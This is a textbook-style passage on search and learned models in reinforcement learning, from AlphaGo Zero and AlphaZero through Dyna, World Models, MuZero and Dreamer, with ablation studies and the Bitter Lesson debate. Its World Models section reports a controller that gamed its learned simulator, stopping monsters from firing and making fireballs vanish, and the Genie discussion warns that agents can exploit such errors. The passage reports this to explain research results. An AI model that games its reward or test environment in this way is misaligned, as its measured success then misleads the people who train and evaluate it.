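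3. *Evaluation.* Run the network once on the position. This gives the priors for the new moves and a value v for the position.
4. *Backup.* Return along the path to the start. Add one visit to each move on it, and include v in each move's average, reversing the sign for the opponent's turns.

The program gets the position that follows each move from the rules of Go, its given model. The selection rule is:

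score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows.

Suppose a position has two moves, a and b, with c = 1 and N = 16, so √N = 4. Move a has had 13 visits and move b has had 3.

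| Moment | Move | P | n | Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 16 visits | a | 0.7 | 13 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.30 |
| After 16 visits | b | 0.3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.55 |
| After 17 visits | a | 0.7 | 13 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| After 17 visits | b | 0.3 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.27 |

The search tries b next, even though the network ranked a above b. Suppose it finds a strong reply for the opponent that leads to a position worth −0.65 to the player choosing between a and b. The average value of b falls to (3 × 0.25 − 0.65) / 4 = 0.025, its score drops below that of a, and the search goes back to a.

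When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average. After 16 visits, b had the better average, but that average was based on only three positions, and a fourth erased its lead. A move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search looks further into it.

### Search results as training targets

The network also learns from the visit counts. If the search above stopped after 17 visits, move a would have 13 of them (76 per cent) and move b would have 4 (24 per cent), compared with the network's priors of 70 and 30 per cent. The visit shares are usually the better guide because they come from looking ahead, so training moves the priors towards them. The next search then starts from better priors and wastes fewer visits on bad moves. Its visit shares are therefore better too, and they become the next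 training targets.

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and played both sides of every game, running 1,600 simulations for each move. For each position it stored the visit shares π and the eventual result z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training adjusted the weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the winner. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player lost, this term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term is a sum over all moves a, and it is smallest when the network's probabilities p match the visit shares. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

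Unlike Samuel's checkers program, AlphaGo Zero could not satisfy its training rule by scoring every position at zero, because z is the actual result of the game. *Amortised planning* means training a network to give in one pass an answer that a search took many steps to compute. AlphaGo Zero combines this training with ordinary search during play.

Go has no element of chance to vary the games, so AlphaGo Zero picked the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited each move. It also mixed random noise into the network's prior probabilities for moves in the current position, with noise making up a quarter of each, so that every move had some chance of being tried. But the same network played both sides. If it misjudged some kind of position and neither side ever exploited the mistake, the games would contain nothing to correct it. Researchers later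 found weaknesses of this sort in strong Go programs.

### What each version dropped

The team compared its programs in a tournament with five seconds per move, using Elo ratings. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Hand-made Go features | Quick games played to the end | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | yes | yes | 3,144 |
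| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | yes | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | yes | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | no | no | no | 5,185 |

The smaller of two versions of AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals.

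To see what human games contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It matched the professionals' choice in 54 per cent of positions, against 49 per cent for the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. But AlphaGo Zero became the better player within 24 hours. It also discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, before settling on variations of its own. Surprisingly, it learned about *ladders* only late in training, though human beginners learn about them almost at once. A ladder is a chase in which one side keeps threatening to capture a group as it runs diagonally across the board.

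The "Zero" in AlphaGo Zero means that the system was given no human games or Go strategy. The designers still supplied the rules and the scoring method. They arranged the network's input as a 19 by 19 grid to match the board, and they turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, which doesn't change a Go position's value. They also tuned the search settings on a preliminary run.

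### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaZero did not use rotations or reflections of the board, since a chess position turned on its side makes no sense. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. It used the same network design and settings for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. The only exception was the amount of exploration noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves in each game.

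As with DQN, only the training method was general. AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game.

| Game | Opponent | Training time | Self-play games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 | – | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were traditional champion programs that used alpha–beta search and hand-made features. The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games in parallel. In Go, the opponent was the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, not the stronger 40-day version.

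Chess programmers objected to the conditions of the match, including the fixed minute per move and Stockfish's small memory for storing positions. In 2018 the team reported another 1,000 games under conditions closer to those of a championship. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, so the original conditions don't explain the result.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, almost 900 times as many. The two ran on different hardware, so these figures compare whole systems. AlphaZero compensated for examining fewer positions by using far more computation on each one and searching more selectively.

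Silver and colleagues suggest a further reason for its success. MCTS averages the network's evaluations, so occasional large errors about single positions tend to cancel out. Suppose ten positions are all level, and the network correctly values nine of them at 0 but gives the tenth 0.8. A minimax search that can choose among them takes the highest value, 0.8, whereas the average is 0.08. The paper reports no experiment that isolates this effect, and averaging can't be essential, because Stockfish has combined alpha–beta search with a small neural network since 2020.

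Dropping the hand-made features made the program harder to interpret. People could still read the search's expected line of play and its visit counts, but the values behind them came from a network whose weights had no labelled meaning, as in TD-Gammon. Researchers later had to run experiments on the network to learn which chess concepts it contained.

### The network without search

The Go tournament also included the 40-day AlphaGo Zero network without search, which processed each position once and played the move with the highest prior probability. It was rated 3,055, against 5,185 for the same network with search. By the Elo formula, this 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. That figure is inferred from results against opponents of intermediate strength, and nobody played enough games to check it, but the gap is very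 large even if the estimate is inexact.

AlphaGo Zero needed search during play to reach superhuman strength. Its strength can't be split into 2,130 points from search and the rest from the network, because each depends on the other. Earlier MCTS programs also searched, but remained far below the top professionals because they lacked good judgement. In a separate test, Silver and colleagues kept the search fixed and compared network designs trained on the same games. Switching from AlphaGo Lee's design to AlphaGo Zero's added about 1,200 points.

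The network was also a strong player by earlier standards. It was rated 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten a professional 5–0 while searching on 176 graphics processors. With that gap, the network would win about 37 per cent of games between them.

The test probably understates what the network had learned, because it used the move probabilities but not the value estimates. A player could have used the value estimates by trying each legal move and picking the one leading to the best-valued position, though this would have required looking one move ahead. Search also contributed to the network's strength, because its move probabilities came from training on the results of millions of searches. A network trained without search might have been much weaker, but the tournament included no such player.

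The 3,055 rating is also for a single network built to work with a search, so its designers had little reason to make it as strong as possible on its own. Researchers later used chess to study whether a larger network, or one trained specifically to play without search, could do without it. The rating also doesn't show what happens inside the network during its single pass. The 79 or so layers might recognise patterns, or they might perform some lookahead themselves.

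### "The Bitter Lesson"

Drawing on results like these, Richard Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. In his account, researchers repeatedly build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a method that can exploit it overtakes theirs.

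Sutton names two methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving with computation more or less without limit. Deep Blue is his example of search. He writes that people working on Go put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and that this effort proved irrelevant or worse once programs combined large-scale search with values learned from self-play. He sees the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision. He advises building in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

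AlphaGo Zero fits this well in one respect, since it used less human knowledge than its predecessors and was stronger. But the rating rose by 1,119 points from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, which both used human games and hand-made features, and by only 327 points from Master to AlphaGo Zero, which used neither. Several things changed between Lee and Master, including the network, the training method and the search, so their effects can't be separated using the ratings alone. Still, most of the improvement came from better methods that people had designed, and comparatively little came from removing human knowledge of Go.

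The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a related point within days of Sutton's essay. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that human ingenuity has moved elsewhere and that Sutton fails to count it. His main example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every place in an image. People designed it that way because they knew that an object stays the same when it moves. A network that had to learn this for itself would need vastly more computation. Brooks also counts the work of choosing a network design, a training procedure and a set of labelled examples as human ingenuity. He objects to how much money and power these networks require, and notes that a person can often learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions.

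AlphaGo Zero used a convolutional network, which Silver and colleagues acknowledge suits Go particularly well because a pattern of stones works much the same anywhere on the board. Brooks's complaint about quantity also applies to AlphaZero, which played 44 million games of chess in training. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

His argument about design has less force for chess. A pawn can do different things on different ranks, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move, so small local detectors suit the game less well. The same network design still beat Stockfish. The team also tried a cruder way of encoding moves in chess and shogi, as one long list with no reference to the board's layout. Training was slightly slower, but the final strength was almost the same. More computation could therefore replace at least some of the human design,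 as Sutton would predict.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that modern vision systems have convolution and certain kinds of invariance built in, but Sutton treats this as minor, while Brooks considers it a large part of why the systems work. Both descriptions fit AlphaZero, which had very little chess knowledge built in but whose design drew on a great deal of knowledge about how to build a learning system.

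People now also debate whether the bitter lesson applies to language models, which learn from human-written text. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, suggests that these models may be evidence against the lesson because they depend on the scale of human data as well as on computation. Rogers quotes Sutton himself describing them as partly a way of putting in human knowledge. AlphaZero is a clearer case because it produced all its own data.

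It could do so only because it had the rules as code, which gave it an exact model of every game it played. Neither Sutton nor Brooks discusses this, though both of Sutton's methods relied on it in Go. For most problems outside board games, nobody can write such rules down.

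## Planning with a learned model: from Dyna to MuZero and Dreamer (1990–2026)

A program without the rules can still plan if it first learns a model from its own experience. Sutton's Dyna (1990) is the simplest version of this idea. After every real move, Dyna applies the Q-learning update to that move and records in its model that action a in state s gave reward r and led to state s′. It then picks a few earlier moves at random, looks up their results in the model, and updates their values as if it had just made them again.

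Simulated moves reduce the number of real moves an agent needs. On the hundred-move path that takes a Q-learner a hundred games, Dyna's model contains every move after one game. If Dyna replays these moves in random order, some of the reward reaches the first move after an average of about 9,900 simulated moves, without a second game. In a 47-position maze from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent needed about 25 games to find a good route without simulated moves, about 5 games with 5 simulated moves for every real one, and about 3 games with 50.

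### Why images were hard

Dyna's original model was a table of past results, which is as impractical for video games as a table of action values. The obvious replacement was a network trained to predict the next screen, but for a long time such networks worked badly. If a ball covers 4 pixels of an 84 by 84 screen, a network that predicts the background perfectly and leaves out the ball gets more than 99.9 per cent of the pixels right. But a player couldn't use its predictions to decide where to move the paddle.

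Errors also build up from one predicted screen to the next, and generating a full screen for every step of every simulated line takes a lot of computation. In the paper that introduced MuZero, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues call pixel-level planning intractable at large scale. They add that model-based methods lagged behind well-tuned model-free ones on Atari, even in how much they learned from a given amount of play.

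### "World Models"

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) avoided part of the problem by predicting a compressed version of the screen. Their agent has three parts. The first is a network that compresses each screen into a short list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and learns to do so by reconstructing the screen from the list. The second is a network with a memory, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The third is a small controller that chooses the action. In a driving game, the latent state had 32 numbers, the controller had 867 weights, and the two networks had nearly 5 million weights between them.

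Ha and Schmidhuber trained the parts one after another. The networks learned from 10,000 games of random play without rewards, and only the controller learned from the score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber and attributes its later success to better tools.

In the driving game, the controller trained in the real game and used the model only as a source of information. It averaged 906 points with both networks, just over the 900 needed to solve the game, and 632 with the compressed screen alone. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the improvement to the second network's information about what is likely to come next. But that network also stores information about earlier screens, which may explain some of the gain, because a single screen doesn't show how fast the car is going.

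The other experiment was closer to Dyna. In a scene from the shooting game Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, and the task counts as solved if the player survives for an average of 750 time steps. This time the second network also predicted whether the player would die, and the controller trained entirely inside the learned model. In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish, neither of which was possible in the real game.

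To make cheating harder, Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to the model's predictions, controlled by a setting τ.

| τ | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

With τ at 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, so the controller learned nothing useful. In the real game it did slightly worse than a random player, which survived 210 steps. Raising τ added randomness, which made the model harder to exploit but eventually too hard to learn from. The experimenters could find the best setting only by testing in the real game.

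Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that this kind of exploitation may be why many earlier researchers learned models but did not use them to replace the real game entirely. They also expected random play to supply enough data only for simple tasks. Random play would never reach most of a harder game, so the agent would have to alternate between improving its policy and collecting new experience.

The Doom model often predicted the wrong number of monsters, but a policy trained in it still worked. This raises the question of how much a model needs to predict correctly.

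### MuZero's three functions

MuZero does not predict screens at all, even in compressed form. It consists of three functions, each of them a network:

representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h turns what the agent has observed so far, such as recent Atari screens, into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a probability for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The superscript k in sᵏ is the number of moves the search has looked ahead.

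The search resembles AlphaZero's, but uses g in place of the rules. It starts from s⁰. For each new move it tries, it applies g once to get the reward and the new latent state, then f once to evaluate that state. After the first step, the search never uses a real board or screen.

In Atari, a line of play can earn points along the way, so the search includes them in its averages. Suppose a simulated line earns 10 points on its first move and none on its second, and f estimates the resulting state's value as 50. With MuZero's discount factor of 0.997, the line is worth 10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 50, or about 59.7. Because Atari scores have no fixed range, the search rescales its averages using the highest and lowest values found so far. It runs 800 simulations for each move in board games and 50 in Atari.

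### The three training losses

For each training example, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game. The function h encodes the situation at the start. Then g processes the next five moves that the player actually made, with no access to the later screens or positions. At the start and after each move, training compares the predictions with what happened in the recorded game:

loss = Σ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

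- The reward loss lʳ compares the predicted reward r with the actual reward u.
- The value loss lᵛ compares the predicted value v with a target z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari, it is the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what would follow.
- The policy loss lᵖ compares the predicted move probabilities p with π, the share of visits that the search gave each move at that point.

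The last term is the same penalty on large weights that AlphaGo Zero used. All three functions train together, so an error in the value predicted after five moves changes h and g as well as f.

This loss doesn't require MuZero to predict the next board or screen. Nor does the latent state g computes for the position after a move have to match the one h would compute from the real position. Board games have no rewards before the end, so Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the reward loss for them. Everything g learned about chess therefore came from predicting who would win and which moves the search would favour.

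This may still lead the network to track the pieces, since it is hard to predict good moves five moves ahead without a rough record of their positions. But the loss does not penalize the network for dropping details that affect neither the result nor the choice of moves. Researchers later tried to decode what these latent states contained.

### What MuZero was still told

DeepMind's blog post *MuZero*, by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), announced that MuZero had mastered the games "without needing to be told the rules". MuZero did learn to predict the results of its moves without being given the rules, but its designers gave it a list of all possible moves and told it which were legal at each position actually reached in a game. They also represented the board as a grid and each chess move by the squares it connects. For chess, they gave the network the last 100 positions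 so that it could predict draws correctly.

After the first move of a search, MuZero could try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. The network learned to give very low probabilities to moves that never occurred in its training games, and to keep predicting the same value once a game had ended.

MuZero could look ahead without the rules, but it needed to play an enormous number of games in an environment that used the real rules to determine the position after each move and the winner. Its dynamics function returned only one next state for each action, so it could not represent a dice roll. The method also did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

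### Scores and experience

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. It became slightly stronger in Go, although it used a smaller network at each position in the search. The 2019 paper does not give the total number of games played. Training took a million updates, each on 2,048 samples from recorded games, while 1,000 of Google's specialised chips generated new games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues reported Atari scores on a scale where random play gets 0 per cent and a human tester gets 100 per cent. The table gives the median and mean over 57 games.

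| System | Frames per game | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 (model-free) | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER (model-free) | 200 million | 431% | not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games with about half the experience, but it still used 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. MuZero Reanalyze used a hundredth of that. It searches situations from old recorded games again with its latest network and trains on the improved results. Like Dyna, it uses computation to learn more from experience it already has.

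MuZero scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, as DQN had. Without rewards, the search has no basis for ranking one move above another, so training the network on the search's visit counts improves it little, however many screens the agent sees.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the theory behind this kind of model. Their definition uses a one-step planning calculation, known as the Bellman operator:

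T v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

The average is over the actions a that a policy might choose in state s and the next states s′ that the model predicts. The function v assigns a value to each state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of such functions if, for every policy and function in those sets, this calculation gives the same answer under both models in every state.

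Suppose an agent can leave a game immediately for 2.5 points or go through a door. The door leads to a red room worth 4 points or a blue room worth 2, with equal probability. One model predicts exactly this and values the door at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. A second model predicts that the door always leads to a grey room worth 3 points. Both models value the door at 3, so an agent using either one will go through it, even though the second model is wrong about what the agent will see.

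If the red room's payoff then drops to 0 and the agent learns this, the first model gives the door a value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent leaves. The second model has no red room behind the door, so it still gives the door a value of 3. The two models were equivalent for the old room values but not for the new ones.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this point. As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models remain equivalent to the real environment. If the sets include every possible policy and function, only a perfect model of the environment remains.

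The argument for accepting a less complete model is that networks have limited capacity. Grimm and colleagues show that the model that best fits the observed transitions may get the values wrong, even when another model of the same kind would get them all right. The best-fitting model may use its capacity on common but unimportant events and miss a rare, important one.

They present MuZero as an example of the principle. MuZero's training covers the kinds of play in its own games and the single goal of scoring well. The principle does not guarantee that its model is accurate for a very different policy or a new goal, and researchers have since tested directly whether it is.

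### Dreamer: predicting the screen after all

The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn models that predict observations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third version, DreamerV3. *Nature* published the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3's model encodes each screen as a latent state and learns to reconstruct the screen from that state and to predict the reward and whether the game will continue. It also learns to predict the next latent state before seeing the next screen.

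Each of these aims prevents a problem with the other. If the model only had to predict its next latent state, the encoder could give every screen the same state, which would be predictable but useless. Having to reconstruct the screen prevents this. If the model only had to reconstruct screens, its latent states might be hard to predict, so another part of the loss trains the encoder to make them more predictable.

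The policy trains on what Hafner and colleagues call imagination. Starting from a situation in a recorded game, the policy and the model together generate about 15 steps of play, entirely in latent states. A second network, the critic, estimates the rewards that would follow. Training makes actions more likely if they led to better results than the critic predicted. In the real game, the policy acts without looking ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, therefore classes the whole Dreamer series as background planning. In this respect Dreamer is closer to Dyna than to MuZero, which searches before each move.

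Hafner and colleagues tested which of Dreamer's training signals mattered on 14 tasks by stopping some of them from shaping the latent states. Performance depended mainly on reconstructing the observations, and less on predicting rewards and values. MuZero takes the reverse approach and uses no reconstruction. The result applies to Dreamer's design and doesn't show that every learned model needs to predict images. *MuDreamer* (2024), for example, describes a version of Dreamer trained without reconstruction.

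DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, though it trained separately on each one. With 200 million frames per Atari game, it did better overall than MuZero while using much less computation. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 1,852 and MuZero scored zero. The model-free method PPO scored 2,368, so DreamerV3's lead over MuZero on this game may not come from its model's ability to learn to predict screens before the agent finds any reward.

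### Diamonds in Minecraft

The best-known test of DreamerV3 was collecting a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make progressively better tools, and dig deep underground, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. The agent earned one point for each of 12 items, ending with the diamond. It saw a small image of the scene and data such as its health and inventory.

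In all ten training runs, DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. None of the three model-free methods in the comparison found any. Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as the first system to find diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a designed sequence of lessons. But by the end of training it got a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of games. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that weak long-term memory may be responsible. The experimenters had also simplified the controls, with single actions for crafting items and an easier way to break blocks.

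*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which had to get a diamond in Minecraft without practising in the game. It learned from a fixed set of recorded play and used the ordinary mouse and keyboard, so getting a diamond meant choosing more than 20,000 actions in sequence. Training has three stages. First, the model learns to predict video, and only a small part of the data has to include the player's actions. Next, the policy learns to imitate the recorded players while the system learns to predict rewards. Finally, the policy improves through reinforcement learning inside the model.

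Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone. It used a hundredth as much recorded data as VPT, OpenAI's earlier Minecraft agent. This is a different kind of efficiency from DreamerV3's, because Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people who had already done the exploring, while DreamerV3 had to discover every step itself.

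An agent that never plays the real game can't find out where its model is wrong, so the designers took several precautions. They added a little noise to the earlier frames the model uses, which makes it less sensitive to its own small errors. They penalised the policy for moving too far from what the recorded players did, because the model had less data on other behaviour. They also kept information about the agent's task from the part of the network that predicts the future. Otherwise, it might have learned that a player who wants wood is about to get some, whatever the player does.

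### Generated worlds

Each version of Dreamer for Minecraft learned a model of that one game, while Google DeepMind's Genie systems generate many different worlds that a person or an agent can move around in. Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2, which built a world from a single image, as a source of unlimited training environments for agents. Genie 3 generates worlds from text descriptions at 24 frames a second, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) wrote that these worlds stay consistent for a few minutes.

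Hafner and colleagues were sceptical about using such systems to train agents. They wrote in 2025 that models like Genie 3 still had trouble with the exact physics of objects and the mechanics of games, and often needed many processors to run one scene in real time. They designed Dreamer 4 to run on a single processor. An agent trained in a world with unreliable physics may learn to exploit the errors, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did with the fireballs.

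Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, it has better physics and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. That would put Genie 3's limit at one minute, shorter than its original announcement implied. Google DeepMind acknowledges that details can still change and objects may disappear, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits, or as the user moves around.

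Two minutes is short next to the roughly 17 minutes that 20,000 actions take in Minecraft. DreamerV3 needed only a few steps of accurate prediction at a time because it could start each imagined sequence from a different moment in a recorded game. An invented world has no recorded games to start from, so an agent learning a long task there would depend on the world staying consistent throughout. The agent would also need a reward, which images alone don't provide.

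In one experiment, Google DeepMind's language model Gemini 4 Argon broke tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, to test what a robot might do before trying it in the real world. The Indian Express describes the experiment but gives no measure of whether it improved the robot's performance. Dreamer 4 achieved a concrete result, collecting diamonds, but its model was trained on the same game in which the agent was tested.

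## Experiments on what the model and the search contribute (2019–2026)

MuZero and DreamerV3 each combine a learned model, planning, large networks and a lot of computation, so their scores alone don't show how much any one part contributes. To measure this, some researchers removed or replaced one part of a system at a time, which is called an *ablation*. Others compared systems with and without a learned model after the same amount of play.

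### MuZero with parts of its search removed

MuZero uses search to set its policy's training targets, to choose its moves during training, which affect the situations it learns from, and to choose its moves when it is evaluated after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some of these purposes.

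They ran ten training runs on each of eight tasks. Five were games: the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero; Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man with changing mazes; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; and Go on a 9 by 9 board. In the other three, the agent controlled a simulated body to swing up a two-link pendulum, make a cheetah run or make a humanoid stand. The full system solved 97 per cent of its Sokoban puzzles and won 72 per cent of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays like a strong amateur.

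The scores below are medians across the tasks, scaled so that a network with random weights gets 0 per cent and full MuZero gets 100.

| Version | Search sets the policy targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | no | no | no | 46.7% |
| Targets only | yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| Data only | no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| Targets and data | yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
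| Full MuZero | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Search was most useful during training. Better targets alone added about 22 points and better data alone about 20. Together they added about 44, so each seems to supply something the other doesn't. Targets mattered more in Sokoban, Go and the cheetah task. Data mattered more in the other five, presumably because an agent that plays well in training reaches situations a weaker one would never see. Search during the test games helped a lot in Go and the pendulum task but made little difference in most others.

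The one-step version still used the learned model to look one move ahead when it computed its training targets, so it was not fully model-free. Hamrick and colleagues compare this to having a Q function and point out that a model-free method could do much the same job. But they didn't run such a method, so the 46.7 per cent is a score for minimal planning, and the table doesn't measure what MuZero gains from having a model at all.

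### Shallow trees, breadth-first search and new mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also limited how many moves ahead the search could look during training, then tested the resulting policy without search. In most tasks the depth hardly mattered. Deeper search helped in Sokoban and Go, but even there a limit of two moves gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, deeper search made the policy worse. In Ms. Pac-Man, two simulations per move were enough for the agent to learn well.

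A short search can produce a policy that takes the distant future into account, probably because training repeats the search many times. The value at the end of a two-move look-ahead already reflects what earlier searches found further ahead, so information about distant rewards moves back through the game a little at a time, as it does in Q-learning.

Another test replaced MuZero's tree search with *breadth-first search*, which tries every move at one depth before going deeper and ignores the policy prior. Performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator in place of the learned model, so errors in the model can't be the whole cause. In Sokoban the agent has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one and pick the action with the highest value. This did much worse than playing the policy's moves without search.

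Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function makes larger errors after moves the policy rarely plays. Suppose the usual move is worth 0.8 and the other four are each worth 0.1. The value function gets the usual move right, but estimates the others at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Breadth-first search picks the move estimated at 0.9, which is really worth 0.1. MuZero's normal search would seldom try that move, because the policy prior gives it a low probability.

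Planning also did little to help agents handle new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model raised scores very slightly with up to 125 simulations per move, but scores dropped sharply with more. Searching with the exact simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

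The planner in the three-position game adapted at once, but it had already learned the new payoff at B. The Minipacman agents had to judge new mazes with values and a policy learned in old ones. Kansky and colleagues' Breakout planner also adapted well, and it searched all the way to a reward instead of stopping at a learned estimate. Hamrick and colleagues describe the problem as a puzzle, because a good model can't make up for values and a policy that don't carry over to a new situation, but if they do carry over, it is unclear why the agent needs a model. The puzzle applies to planners that stop searching early and rely on learned estimates, which includes nearly all planners for long games.

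### Where MuZero's model is accurate

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined the model itself. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart; Lunar Lander, in which it lands a spacecraft; and Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the rewards that the model predicted, r̂, with the rewards that the real environment gave, r:

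error = | (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …) − (r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + γ²r̂₃ + …) |

In Cart Pole, for example, the agent gets 1 point for every step the pole stays up. If a sequence of four actions drops the pole after two steps, but the model predicts it will stay up for all four, the error is 2 (ignoring the discount).

When the agent followed its own policy, the model's errors were close to zero over the first steps but grew steadily with the length of the sequence. They grew within the 5 or 10 steps that training had covered, so the model was not value equivalent even for the policy that had supplied its data. He and his colleagues then tried every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The model predicted rewards less accurately for sequences the agent was less likely to play.

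In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because searching deeper in a model won't find a better way of playing if the model wrongly predicts that it will go badly.

To see how much the model contributed to planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network in the search with estimates from random moves played inside the model. They ran this search both with the policy prior and with equal probabilities for all moves.

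| Task | Learned model without the policy prior | Learned model with the policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | works partly, but much worse than with an exact model | better than the policy alone |
| Lunar Lander | fails | better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | fails | no better than the policy alone |

The policy prior in MuZero therefore directs the search to promising moves, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps it close to the agent's usual play, where the model is more reliable. This makes it harder for the search to find anything very different from what the agent already does.

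In all three tasks that Jinke He and colleagues studied, MuZero played substantially better throughout training with its normal search, including the value network, than with its policy alone. Hamrick and colleagues had found only a small benefit from search in most of their tasks. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the policies in the earlier study may have converged. Training moves the policy towards the results of the search, so by the end the policy may already choose the moves that the search would recommend. Halfway through training, the search still improves on the policy. Hamrick and colleagues took their scores from the last tenth of training, which fits this explanation, but the two studies have no task in common and neither tested the explanation directly.

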